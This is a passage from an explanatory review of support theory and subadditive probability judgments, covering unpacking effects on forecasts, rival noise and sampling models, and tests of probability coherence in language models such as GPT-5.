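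The critics conclude that the effect is real on average but comes at least partly from a minority of people who lose track of the total or combine the percentages wrongly. The pollen result is also compatible with Karmarkar and Kupor's explanation. The unnumbered slider adds some noise to all of these experiments, and many people complained that they had aimed for 58 and missed.

These results are consistent with the axioms of support theory, because the theory describes how people get from evidence to a probability, and these readers already had the probability. The results do limit the general prediction that naming an event's causes makes it seem more likely, because that happened only when the causes were listed without numbers.

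### When a list raises, leaves or lowers a judgment

The table combines these conditions with those from the earlier experiments. Most rows compare one judgment of a list with one judgment of the packed description. The first row instead compares the whole with a sum of separate answers. No study here found that naming unlikely examples lowers such a sum.

| Condition | Effect on the judged total | Evidence |
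|---|---|---|
| People judge three or more parts separately and someone adds the answers | Usually raises it | Tversky and Koehler's causes of death; the physicians and search planners |
| The list names a likely possibility that people had overlooked | Raises it | Rottenstreich and Tversky's hung jury |
| The list names unusual examples with strong support | Raises it | Sloman and colleagues |
| The list gives the causes of a stated risk without their percentages | Raises it | Karmarkar and Kupor |
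| The examples come from different parts of the category | Raises it compared with similar examples | Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2022) |
| People imagine more and more causes themselves | Raises it, then lowers it again | Biswas and colleagues |
| The list names typical examples | Leaves it unchanged | Sloman and colleagues |
| People have an example in mind but the question does not name it | Leaves it unchanged | Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2001) |
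| The question lists the parts of every hypothesis | Leaves it nearly unchanged | Kramer |
| The list names unusual examples with weak support | Lowers it | Sloman and colleagues |
| The list spells out details that people already have in mind | Often lowers it | Redden and Frederick |
| Each cause has its own percentage | Lowers it on average, but less or not at all when readers keep track of the total | Karmarkar and Kupor; *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* |
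| People judge two contrary statements about an unfamiliar subject | Total falls below 100% | Macchi and colleagues |

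## Task times and political futures: which answer came closer to the truth

A list can raise or lower a judgment, but neither result shows whether the list brought people closer to the truth. Some researchers have tested this by comparing people's answers with later outcomes, such as how long a job took, how much someone spent or whether a country broke up.

### Listing the steps of a task

People tend to expect to finish a task sooner than they do, even when they know similar tasks have taken longer. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Kruger and Evans (2004), in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate*, drew on support theory to propose that it happens because people don't think of all the steps in a task, and so leave out the time the missing ones need.

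In one set of experiments, some people listed the parts of a task before estimating how long it would take. In one study, people predicted how many days their Christmas shopping would take, either straight away or after listing everyone they planned to buy gifts for. Other tasks were getting ready for a date and formatting a document, which involved steps such as adding italics and special characters. According to *Bigger Not Better* (Peetz, Buehler and colleagues, 2015), people who made a list gave longer estimates. These were consistently less biased, because the estimates made without a list were too short.

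People's estimates can become more accurate on average without becoming better at showing who will take longer. Suppose that three people need 20, 30 and 40 minutes for a task and each predicts 20. If they all predict 30 after listing the steps, the average is exactly right, but the predictions still don't show who will be slowest. Kruger and Evans found that listing the steps usually did not improve predictions of who would take longer. Participants' estimates were also too low to begin with in every study, so any method that lengthened all estimates by a moderate amount would have reduced the bias.

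Later studies of task times are less encouraging. Huang (2021) had online workers unpack a to-do list and found no reduction in the planning fallacy, although a single comparison of survey answers is only weak evidence against the effect. Carney (2023) found that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty was aleatory, meaning it came from chance rather than lack of knowledge. That study had not yet compared the estimates with how long the tasks took.

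The result also depends on who writes the list. In their work on task durations, Hadjichristidis and colleagues chose which steps to mention. Students estimated that a formatting job would take 8.5 minutes on average when the question named no steps, 6.2 minutes when it named italics and boldface, and 12.7 minutes when it named special phonetic characters. The position of a step mattered too. Students estimated that preparing for a date would take 74 minutes on average when the question named the first step, taking off their jogging clothes, 49 minutes when it named the last step, putting on their chosen outfit, and 58 minutes when it named no steps. These averages weight men and women equally. Naming typical steps, such as taking a shower, made no reliable difference.

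None of these students actually formatted the document or got dressed, so the experiments do not show which estimate was most accurate. But estimates of 6 and 13 minutes for formatting the same document cannot both be right. Kruger and Evans avoided some of this problem by having people write their own lists.

### Listing what you will buy

Peetz and colleagues looked for cases where the packed prediction was already about right. Earlier research suggested that students underestimate their spending for a week but not their spending on a specific event. If unpacking corrected only inaccurate predictions, it should raise the weekly predictions and leave the event predictions unchanged.

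Students predicted their spending and later reported what they had spent. Some listed each expected purchase and its price before predicting the total. The others made the list after predicting, so that any effect of listing on spending would be the same in both groups. The table gives average amounts in the students' local currency.

| Spending on | Predicted, no list first | Actual | Predicted, after a list | Actual |
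|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week (first study) | 83 | 131 | 170 | 173 |
| A weekend | 60 | 73 | 117 | 79 |
| A vacation | 416 | 489 | 624 | 517 |
| A week (last study) | 112 | 150 | 179 | 180 |
| One event, such as a dinner or concert | 48 | 51 | 105 | 80 |

Listing raised every prediction, by about 50% to 117%. It removed the underestimate for the two weeks, but produced overestimates for the weekend, the vacation and the single event, where the packed predictions were close to the truth or only somewhat low. The last study is the best comparison because it assigned students from the same sample to predict either a week or an event.

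Even the success with weekly spending is somewhat uncertain. In the first study, the students who made the list first also spent more than the others (173 compared with 131), although both groups had made a list by the end of the session. If they had spent only 131, their predictions would have been 30% too high. The same calculation for the last study gives 19%. The groups were small and many students dropped out before reporting their spending, so the difference in spending could be due to chance. Listing clearly raised the predictions, but it may not have raised them by the right amount.

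The lists were poor forecasts. In the first study, students bought only about half of the items they had listed, and about half of what they bought was not on the list. The average prediction can still be accurate because listed items that go unbought can offset unlisted purchases in the total. In three of the five comparisons, predictions made after a list also tracked individual differences in spending less closely than predictions made without one. For the weekend, the correlation between predicted and actual spending was 0.80 without the list and 0.19 with it.

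### Canada in pieces

In these studies, unpacking at worst inflated a budget. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that it did more harm when experts unpacked political events. For almost 20 years he collected experts' predictions about politics and economics and compared them with what happened, reporting the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

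Tetlock divided the experts into hedgehogs, who know one big idea and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and are more willing to change their minds. Foxes were the more accurate forecasters, according to Jason Collins's summary in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. They also seemed the most likely to benefit from imagining a wide range of futures.

Scenario consultants sell that exercise to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Tetlock tried it on his experts with two subjects, the possible breakup of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. For Canada, the experts assigned probabilities to combinations of separatist election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility, instead of judging only whether Quebec would secede.

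Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the simple question added up to about 100%. Afterwards, their probabilities for the detailed scenarios added up to 158% on average, close to the 164% of the physicians who judged a heart patient's future. According to Collins, the foxes' total was 209%. A commentary on the same chapter (Econlib, 2006) says that the foxes who specialized in the subject were the most affected. Perhaps a specialist on Canada can imagine a convincing story for almost any scenario. Hedgehogs were more inclined to dismiss strange possibilities, which protected them. Tetlock's explanation for the inflated totals is that the stories are vivid and plausible and "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus."

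The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Scenario exercises often end with people adjusting their probabilities to total 100%. When the foxes did this, they did not return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

A hypothetical example shows why the adjustment fails. A forecaster starts with a 70% chance that Canada stays united and a 30% chance that it breaks up. She then judges four breakup scenarios at 22% each, or 88% in total, and still gives unity 70%, so her probabilities add up to 158%. Dividing both figures by 1.58 brings the total back to 100%, with 44% for unity and 56% for a breakup. But she now thinks a breakup is more likely, contrary to her original forecast and to what happened. Dividing would have restored that forecast only if the exercise had inflated both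 probabilities by the same factor.

### Rescaling the numbers

Correcting the total can still be worthwhile when someone has only the inflated figures. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts a fictional case in which a detainee belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in each. Assuming that the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives correct probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% for comparison.

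Half of the analysts used the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a standard technique in which the analyst checks every piece of evidence against every hypothesis. Their probabilities for the four tribes totaled 177%, compared with 154% for the analysts who used no set method. The difference could be due to chance, but the technique did not eliminate subadditivity. When the same analysts judged only whether the detainee was from a friendly or a hostile tribe, each group's total was close to 100%.

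Mandel and colleagues then replaced each analyst's four figures with the closest set that totals 100%. For example, an analyst's answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% would each drop by five points. This reduced the average distance from the correct probabilities from 23 points to 15, and averaging all 50 analysts' corrected figures reduced it to 9. The gain from correction owes little to the analysts' knowledge. Correcting random numbers in the same way reduced their distance by about the same proportion, from 33 points to 21, because any set of figures that totals far more than 100% is obviously wrong.

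This kind of correction always helps, at least when the score is the sum of the squared errors. In the example, suppose the third hypothesis is true. The errors before the correction are 20, 30, 60 and 30 points, and their squares (as fractions of 1) total 0.58. After it, the errors are 15, 25, 65 and 25 points, and the squares total 0.57. The improvement would also be 0.01 if any of the other three were true. But the corrected figures are guaranteed to beat only the inflated ones. They may not beat the forecast a person would have given before seeing the list, and for Tetlock's foxes they did not.

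Researchers have also tried coherence weighting, which gives forecasters more weight in the group's average when their related judgments come closer to adding up correctly. Under the formula Mandel and colleagues used, an analyst who answers 50% for each of the four tribes gets about 8% of the weight of a perfectly coherent one. This weighting did slightly worse than weighting everyone equally.

The method has worked better elsewhere. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Robert Collins, Mandel and colleagues cite gains for forecasts of sports, economic indicators and American presidential elections. They also reanalyzed an experiment in which 58 students judged related statements, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Someone who knows the answer can easily give coherent figures, so coherence can be a sign of knowledge.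 It is a weaker sign when students see all the statements together, because they can then make the numbers add up without knowing the answer. Collins and colleagues also found that a person's coherence on one task did little to predict their accuracy on another.

Training may prevent some of the errors that scenarios cause. In a later forecasting tournament, Tetlock and his collaborators taught some participants to develop scenarios and to make the probabilities of all options add up to 100%. They taught others probabilistic reasoning instead. Jason Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes this training, which took less than an hour a year, as a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgment.

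### Forgotten parts and vivid stories

Unpacking improved estimates of task times and weekly spending because the packed estimates had left out real work and expenses. Phonetic characters, for example, make a document take longer to format whether or not the person estimating the time has thought of them. But the experts on Canada already knew that Quebec might secede, and their original probabilities added up correctly. The scenarios mostly made familiar possibilities more vivid, and the experts mistook that vividness for likelihood.

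The items on the lists also differ in how many can happen. Every step in formatting the document has to happen, so remembering one adds time the job will really take. Purchases are less certain, and students made only about half of the ones they listed. At most one of the scenarios for Canada could occur. If a forecaster overestimates each of ten such scenarios by a few percentage points, all ten errors add to the total.

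Unpacking a prediction into likely items can still make it less accurate. In the last spending study, students had foreseen 76% of their purchases for a single event but only 59% for a week. Unpacking nevertheless led them to overestimate spending for the event and not for the week, because their packed prediction for the event was already accurate.

Predicting details can also make people less accurate when they give a single answer for the whole, with no separate probabilities to add up. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* reports 19 experiments in which 10,895 people made predictions about 724 professional sports games. Those who predicted details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting general outcomes, such as which team would win. Inattention and fatigue did not explain the effect. Thinking about hits may have drawn people's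 attention away from better evidence about which team was stronger.

Past results are the best guide to whether a packed answer is too low. In an earlier study that Peetz and colleagues describe, students predicted that they would spend about 30% less in the coming week than they had in an earlier week, but they spent about the same. Using the earlier week's spending as the prediction would have been more accurate on average, without any unpacking. Tetlock's experts also predicted less accurately than simple formulas that carried the recent past forward.

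## Random error and limited recall as rival explanations

Support theory attributes high totals to the way events are described, because a phrase such as "natural causes" brings too little evidence to mind. But the parts can also add up to more than the whole if people hold coherent beliefs and make random errors in turning them into numbers. This can happen because an estimate for a rare category has more room to be too high than too low. There was a hint of this in the experiment on telephone digits and family sizes.

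### Misread memories

In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts assume that people judge how common something is by counting remembered cases. Someone asked how often it rains goes through the days she remembers, checks whether each was rainy, and divides the number she counted as rainy by the total. Each check has the same probability d of going wrong, whether the day was rainy or dry.

Suppose that she remembers 100 days, 20 of them rainy, and that d is 10%. On average she correctly counts 18 of the rainy days and wrongly counts 8 of the 80 dry ones, so she answers 26%. The errors do not balance, because there are more dry days to misread. If P is the true share in memory, then

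mean judgment = (1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

This pulls every judgment towards 50%. With d at 10%, people judge an event with a probability of 80% to be 74% likely on average. The average judgment cannot fall below d, however rare the event.

If an event has n mutually exclusive parts, each part's judgment includes its own d, while the judgment of the whole includes only one:

sum of the parts = (1 − 2d)P + nd

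judgment of the whole = (1 − 2d)P + d

difference = (n − 1)d

In the invented town, heart disease caused 30% of deaths, cancer 25% and other natural causes 35%. With d at 10%, people would estimate these at 34%, 30% and 38%, which add up to 102%. They would estimate natural causes as a whole at 82%, which is 20 points, or 2d, less than the sum of the parts. When n parts cover every possibility, P is 1 and the estimates add up to 1 + (n − 2)d. That total is 100% for two possibilities and grows by d with each one added. The model therefore reproduces both binary complementarity and the growing excess without assuming that wording has any effect.

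### Sums in which the errors cancel

By the union rule, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is zero for any two events. If people misread their memories at a constant rate d, their average judgment of an event with probability P is (1 − 2d)P + d. These average judgments should satisfy the union rule too, because the d terms in the two added judgments cancel those in the two subtracted ones.

Costello and Watts tested this with judgments about Irish weather. In their first experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of conditions, such as "cloudy" and "cold", along with "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". In 49% of cases, they judged the "and" event more probable than one of its components, which it cannot be. Yet the combination of four judgments averaged only 0.7 points on a 100-point scale.

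A second experiment, with 66 students and nine pairs, added questions such as "cold and not windy". These questions allow combinations in which some of the errors do not cancel.

| Combination of judgments | Errors left over | Average, in points |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | None | −3.9 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B) | None | 3.8 |
| P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A) | d | 26.5 |
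| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2d | 48.7 |

The last two rows test subadditivity by dividing a whole into two parts and then three. The model predicts that the excess will double, and it nearly did. Three other combinations that leave one d averaged between 22.5 and 26.2 points, and another that leaves 2d averaged 52.7. Support theory is consistent with these figures but does not predict them.

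The evidence for cancellation is less consistent. The first two combinations each differed from zero by nearly four points, in opposite directions. Costello and Watts emphasize the average over both, −0.01, in which these deviations offset each other.

Averaging, a different mistake, would also pass all these tests. Suppose people judge both "cold and windy" and "cold or windy" as the average of their figures for "cold" and "windy". With cold at 60% and windy at 40%, both combined events get 50%, and the first combination is 60 + 40 − 50 − 50 = 0. If they treat "not windy" as 100% minus "windy" and average that too, the last two rows come to 50 and 100 points. People who averaged half the time and otherwise followed probability theory would therefore produce 0, 25 and 50, close to what Costello and Watts found. Costello and Watts reject averaging because it would make people overrate nearly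 every "and" event, but that objection is weaker if people average only some of the time.

Students with larger leftover errors overrated "and" events more often (a correlation of 0.57). Part of this link is automatic, since a high answer for "cold and windy" raises both measures.

### Correcting for a small sample

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, get the same averages without assuming any misreading. They ask how someone should turn a few remembered or imagined cases into a probability. Suppose a visitor to a fair wonders whether she can knock a coconut off its stand with a ball, imagines one throw, and sees it succeed. Her sample has a 100% success rate, but it would be foolish to call success certain.

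A better method is to begin with a prior, a belief about the probability before considering any cases, and then revise it. In this model, the prior has the effect of adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to a sample of N cases:

estimate = (successes + β) / (N + 2β)

With β at 1, one success in one throw gives 2/3. The average estimate over many samples again follows the noise formula, with d = β/(N + 2β). The noise model attributes the pull toward 1/2 to error, but in this model it is a sensible precaution that makes individual estimates more accurate, even though the estimates as a set do not add up.

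The size of the effect is harder to explain this way. A d of 25%, as in the weather experiment, requires N to be 2β, which is two remembered days per question if β is 1. Zhu and colleagues estimated β at 0.27 from how often phrases such as "fair chance" and "doubtful" occur in a large collection of British English. With that value, even a single remembered case gives a d of only 17.5%.

The two models predict different conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a frosty day is also icy. Suppose that 10 of 100 remembered days were both frosty and icy, the other 90 were neither, and d is 10%. Under the noise model, a person looking for frosty days finds 9 real ones and 9 misread ones. She then reads 8.1 of the real ones and 0.9 of the misread ones as icy, so her answer is 9 out of 18, or 50%. Under the Bayesian sampler, she thinks only of frosty days, all of which were icy, and the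 correction lowers her answer from 100% to 90%.

Zhu and colleagues had 59 students judge two pairs of closely related descriptions of English weather, a rare pair ("icy" and "frosty") and a common pair ("normal" and "typical"). For each pair, they calculated four combinations of judgments that should average zero under the noise model. Their own sampler model predicts averages above zero for the rare pair and below zero for the common pair. Seven of the eight averages differed reliably from zero in the direction the sampler predicts, and the sampler gave the best fit for 40 of the 59 students.

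In an experiment with 84 people and more loosely related pairs, such as "cold" and "rainy", the sampler fit the average judgments of 52 of them better than the noise model did. But when Zhu and colleagues tested the models against the full spread of each person's answers, the sampler did better only if they assumed small samples. When they allowed larger samples, the noise model did as well as the sampler in one experiment and better in the other.

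*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) extended the correction to questions with more than two answers. A person who thinks of M categories adds the same number of imaginary cases to each, which pulls estimates towards 1/M. This explains why people answered close to 1/7 when the question about Sunday brought seven days to mind. The noise model always pulls estimates towards 1/2, so it cannot explain partition dependence. The extension also explains the weight people put on equal shares. With three real cases and one imaginary case per category, the weight is 2/5 for two categories and 5/8 for five, and it shrinks as people know more.

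### Totals too high for a constant pull

For a complete list of possibilities, the noise model and the original Bayesian sampler predict the same total, 1 + (n − 2)d. Some totals that support theory explains do not fit this formula.

The physicians who judged a heart patient's prognosis gave four outcomes probabilities totaling 164%, which the models can produce only if d is 32%. No outcome should then average less than 32%, but death in hospital averaged 14%. If d were 14%, the largest value consistent with that average, the total could not exceed 128%, and the confidence interval for the actual total starts at 134%. The 14% is uncertain because the groups were small. The models could also let d vary by outcome, but then they would no longer predict the total.

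The experiment on college majors is a stronger test, because the same people judged every question. The total of 142% for the physics course implies a d of 21%, and the 218% for statistics implies a d of 59%, which would mean that people misread their memories more often than not. A constant d would also give the same total, 1 + 2d, for every course, even with the noise model's formula for conditional probabilities. In the Bayesian sampler, d cannot exceed 1/3 when β is at most 1, the range that Zhu and colleagues used, so four majors could total at most 167%. If stronger evidence means more remembered cases, the sampler's total should also fall as evidence gets stronger. In the experiment the total rose, as the discounting formula of Koehler and colleagues predicts.

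The search planners' answers support the same conclusion. The probabilities they gave for five segments of the search area totaled 25 points more than the probability for the whole, and those for five ways out of it totaled 53 points more. If every judgment were inflated by the same amount d, the excess should have been 4d both times, since each whole was split into five parts. However, each group had only 16 planners.

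Neither model can produce the totals below 100% that Macchi and colleagues found for two contrary statements, because under a symmetrical pull the two judgments always total 100% on average.

### One judgment, two wordings

The noise model differs most sharply from support theory in predicting the same average answer for "natural causes" and "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause", because both descriptions refer to the same remembered deaths and so have the same P. The (n − 1)d excess arises only when someone adds up several answers. Random error is therefore a rival explanation for explicit subadditivity but not for implicit subadditivity.

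Costello and Watts later allowed for people misreading more often when a question contains "and" or "or", which also helps to account for the four-point misses in the weather experiment. A list could then change a single judgment, but only by pulling it closer to 50%. A judgment of 20% would rise and one of 80% would fall, whatever the list named. The experiment on hated pets does not fit this, because extra misreading could not lower the packed answer of 56% below 50%, but naming horses lowered it to 45%. Naming tarantulas should have lowered it by as much, but did not lower it at all.

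The Bayesian sampler of 2020 has the same limit. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2023 paper, and note that Tversky and Koehler made a similar argument in 1994 against a "regressive model", which pulls judgments towards the middle.

### A search that starts from the examples

Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, explain these single judgments by the order in which possibilities come to mind. In their model, a person considers one possibility at a time and thinks of a new one at each step. If the new one is at least as probable as the current one, she moves to it. If it is less probable, she moves with a probability equal to its probability divided by the current one's, so she accepts one that is half as probable half the time. Otherwise she stays and counts the current possibility again. Her judgment is the share of steps she spent inside the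 category.

Statisticians use a search method called Markov chain Monte Carlo for calculations too large to do exactly. A long enough search gives the right answer wherever it starts, but the result of a short search depends on the starting point. Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the search starts from an example named in the question, or from a random possibility if the question names none.

In a hypothetical case, a patient has an 80% chance of food poisoning, a 10% chance of stomach cancer and a 10% chance of a cold, so the chance of a digestive disease is 90%. A doctor considers a starting diagnosis and takes one further step.

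- **"A digestive disease":** she starts from a random diagnosis, chosen in proportion to its probability, and her answers average 90%.
- **"Food poisoning or another digestive disease":** she starts from food poisoning. The next diagnosis she thinks of is equally likely to be cancer or a cold, and she accepts either only one time in eight. She therefore ends on a cold about 6% of the time. The category gets 100% of the first step and 94% of the second, an average of 97%.
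- **"Stomach cancer or another digestive disease":** she starts from cancer. Both alternatives are at least as probable, so she always moves, and half the time she moves to a cold. The average is (100% + 50%) / 2, or 75%.

The search leaves the category more easily after an unlikely example than after a likely one. With a third step, the answers for the two lists are 95% and 82%, both closer to 90% than they were after two steps.

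Dasgupta and colleagues ran four experiments online. In the first, 59 people imagined that a friend had named one object in a scene, such as a pillow, and judged the chance that the scene also contained an object starting with a certain letter. Naming likely objects, such as an armchair and an alarm clock, raised the average judgment, while naming unlikely ones, such as an arch and an airplane, lowered it. In the second, 180 people saw lists of objects that were likely in one scene and unlikely in another. A crosswalk, for example, is likely in a scene with a road but unlikely in one with a sink. The lists again lowered judgments when the objects were unlikely, but did not raise them when the objects were likely.

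The model also predicts that a shorter search will make both effects stronger, and the third and fourth experiments each supported half of this prediction. In the third, which cut the time limit from 20 seconds to 5, quicker answers showed a larger rise but no larger fall. In the fourth, people had to remember three digits while they judged, and this produced a larger fall but no larger rise.

The model also has trouble with an earlier finding that students who had just memorized the word "horses" did not lower their judgments. One might expect a search to start from whatever is fresh in the mind, so the model works only if examples in the question set the starting point and recent memories do not. To explain binary complementarity, it must also assume that people use the same search for a hypothesis and its alternative. If the medical students had started from the outcome in their question,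 those asked about survival and those asked about death would both have answered too high, and their averages would have totaled more than the observed 99%.

| Finding | Support theory | Noise model and Bayesian sampler | Search from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts add up to more than the whole | Explains it | Explain it | Explains it if each search starts from its own part |
| The excess doubles from two parts to three in weather judgments | Allows it | Predict it | Makes no specific prediction |
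| Stronger evidence raises the total for four majors | Explains it, with the discounting formula | Do not explain it | Makes no specific prediction |
| Naming a likely but forgotten possibility raises one judgment | Explains it | Do not explain it | Explains it |
| Naming an unlikely example lowers one judgment | Rules it out | Do not explain it | Explains it |

The accounts can be combined, since a person could start searching from the examples in a question and then correct for having considered only a few cases. The 2023 model of Zhu and colleagues does this, so in principle it can explain both the high totals and the effects of wording on a single judgment. They did not simulate the wording effects, because that would have required assumptions about how probable each possibility is and which ones are close together in the mind.

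## Language models asked about wholes and parts

People now ask language models for probability estimates, including estimates broken down into parts, so any tendency to overrate the parts would affect anyone who relies on the answers. Models are also easier to test than people, because a researcher can ask each question in a fresh session with no record of the others. Any contradictory answers then come from the same model, which could not adjust one answer to fit another.

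In an early test, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Jian-Qiao Zhu, one of the researchers behind the Bayesian sampler, and Thomas Griffiths found that models broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors. The errors were smaller in larger models, according to Jhang's summary in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026). GPT-5 now satisfies some of the rules almost exactly, but other models still break them, and a single model can err in opposite directions depending on how researchers obtain its probabilities.

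### Ten questions about three labels

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested for subadditivity and the unpacking effect with short classification tasks. In 100 of its 160 items, the task was to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In one item, the premise is about what routine screening for substance abuse would require of emergency staff, and the hypothesis is that routine screening has no impact on preventing substance abuse. People disagree about such items. Of 100 people who labeled this one, 60 chose contradiction, 37 neutral and 3 entailment. The other 60 items asked whether passages from medical research support answering a question with yes, no or maybe.

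Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item. For each label X, Li and colleagues asked whether the item's label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is either of the other two. They also asked which label applies, for a total of ten questions per item, and sent each question separately.

Li and colleagues compared two models. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, returns a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is a general language model from Alibaba that anyone can download. They read Qwen's probabilities in two ways, from its first word and from numbers it wrote out.

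Coherent answers must average 33% for the questions about a single label and 67% for the questions about the other two, whichever labels are correct. Errors can therefore be detected without knowing the right answers. The table gives the average probability of "yes", and its last row is the sum for the three single labels.

| Question | Coherent | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, written numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
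| "The label is X" | 33% | 38% | 24% | 34% |
| "The label is not X" | 67% | 67% | 50% | 71% |
| "The label is either Y or Z" | 67% | 62% | 43% | Not asked |
| Total for the three labels | 100% | 114% | 71% | 103% |

Jev's answers are subadditive, as support theory predicts for people. The three probabilities added up to more than 100% on 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's first-word probabilities totaled less than 100% on 132 items. The totals of its written numbers averaged 103%, which is nearly coherent, but the breakdown by type of question implies totals of about 91% for the pairs of statements and 122% for the medical passages.

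Neither model showed the unpacking effect. Support theory predicts a higher probability for "either Y or Z" than for "not X", because the first phrase names the possibilities that "not X" leaves implicit. Jev's answers for "either Y or Z" were instead 5 points lower on average, and Qwen's were 6 points lower. Jev did show explicit subadditivity, since it gave "either Y or Z" 62% but gave Y and Z a total of 76% when it judged them separately.

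The missing effect is weaker evidence against support theory than it looks, because every question began with a paragraph that named and defined all three labels. The list therefore could not remind the model of anything, just as listing the even faces of a die would not remind anyone of a new possibility. Qwen's result is also less certain, because its first word was often neither "yes" nor "no" when the question contained a list.

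### Repeat noise and the choice of readout

Jev sometimes gives different numbers for the same question, and this random variation alone can keep its probabilities for a statement and its negation from adding up to 100%. Li and colleagues therefore asked every question twice. The two answers differed by 1.2 points on average, enough to put a coherent system's totals about 1.3 points away from 100%. Jev's totals were off by 6.4 points. Averaging the two answers to each question reduced this only to 6.3, so random variation explains little of it.

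This also counts against random error as the source of the 114% total, at least as the noise model describes it. For three possibilities, a total of 114% implies a d of 14%, and the formula then gives 38% for a single label and 62% for its complement, which match Jev's averages for single labels and for lists. But a constant d would inflate the totals equally on all items, and Jev's errors were concentrated where it gave middling probabilities. When it gave a single label a probability between 30% and 70%, the sum of its probabilities for the statement and its negation differed from 100% by 14 points. When it gave a label a probability within 10 points of 0% or 100%, the difference was 2 points.

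The method of reading a probability from the model made a larger difference than noise did. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The first-word method takes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the start of the answer and divides the probability of "yes" by their sum. If "yes" has 30% and "no" has 60%, the model's probability for "yes" is 30/90, or 33%. The other method is to ask the model to write a probability for each answer.

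With the first-word method, the probabilities of a statement and its negation added up to 74% on average, and Qwen rejected both in 196 of 480 pairs. When Qwen wrote its probabilities as numbers, they added up to 105% on average, and it accepted both statements in 47 pairs and rejected both in 10. The written numbers were also coarse, as 70% of them were either 5% or 95%. A study that used only one method would have reported totals that were either too low or too high as a property of the model.

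Li and colleagues checked two other explanations for the gap between the models. First, answers close to 0% or 100% have little room to miss, so a system that gives extreme answers can look more coherent than it is. But among pairs where the two models gave similar probabilities for the single label, Jev's average miss was 2.8 points and Qwen's first-word miss was 25.7. Second, a model might misread the double negative "not contradiction", but dropping such labels widened the gap.

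Jev's multiple-choice answers always total 100%, but they differed from its yes-or-no answers about the same labels by 9 points on average. Rescaling the yes-or-no answers to total 100% did not bring the two sets closer. Li and colleagues advise against combining probabilities from different kinds of question in one decision.

The study is small. It covers two subjects, always with three labels, and compares Jev with a single language model whose reasoning mode was off. Each type of question had only one wording. Jev's answers to "not X" and "either Y or Z", which are equivalent with three labels, differed by 6 points on average. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation was off from 100% by about as much, so some of the incoherence may be sensitivity to wording in general.

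That sensitivity to wording can be extreme. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Jev had to choose which was more probable, that a person has a certain occupation or that the person has that occupation and belongs to an activist group. The first is always at least as probable as the second. Jev chose the first in all 500 trials with the original wording and in none of 500 with an edited version.

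### GPT-5 and American voters

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compares GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, with 553 Americans. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, each participant had answered 78 questions about whether Trump or Biden would win particular states, alone or in combination. The researchers ran GPT-5 once for each participant, using the same questions and a prompt that gave the participant's age, gender, education and home state.

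For each state, the chances of a Trump win and a Biden win should total 100%. People's totals differed from 100% by 25 points on average, and GPT-5's by less than a hundredth of a point. Two states have four possible combinations of winners, whose chances should also total 100%. For these, people's totals were off by 125 points on average and GPT-5's by about a tenth of a point. A total can be at most 100 points too low, so some people's totals must have been far too high. GPT-5 judged the four combinations in separate questions and showed essentially no subadditivity.

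GPT-5 had access to its last seven questions and answers, which made consistency easier than it would be in separate sessions. It may have made some answers agree with earlier ones. Imannezhad and colleagues chose this window to imitate human short-term memory and did not test other lengths.

The remaining errors fit this explanation. GPT-5 judged a combination more probable than one of its parts in 19% of cases, compared with 59% for people. The questions about single states came first, and GPT-5 could no longer see them by the fourteenth question, so it judged most combinations without its earlier figures for their parts.

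GPT-5 also had an advantage because the 2020 results were public before its release. Imannezhad and colleagues repeated the test in 100 runs about the 2028 election, naming only the parties. The totals were no less accurate and the rate of errors on combinations fell to 13%, so knowing the outcome does not explain GPT-5's coherence.

Complementarity is harder to check when a model answers in words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what number from 0 to 100 each of 11 probability expressions stands for. The numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" totaled about 96 on average, compared with 85 in surveys of people. The two words need not be exact complements, so totals below 100 are not necessarily errors. But a reader who converts a model's "unlikely" to a number and subtracts it from 100 may get a higher figure than the model gives for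 "likely".

### Asking for several estimates at once

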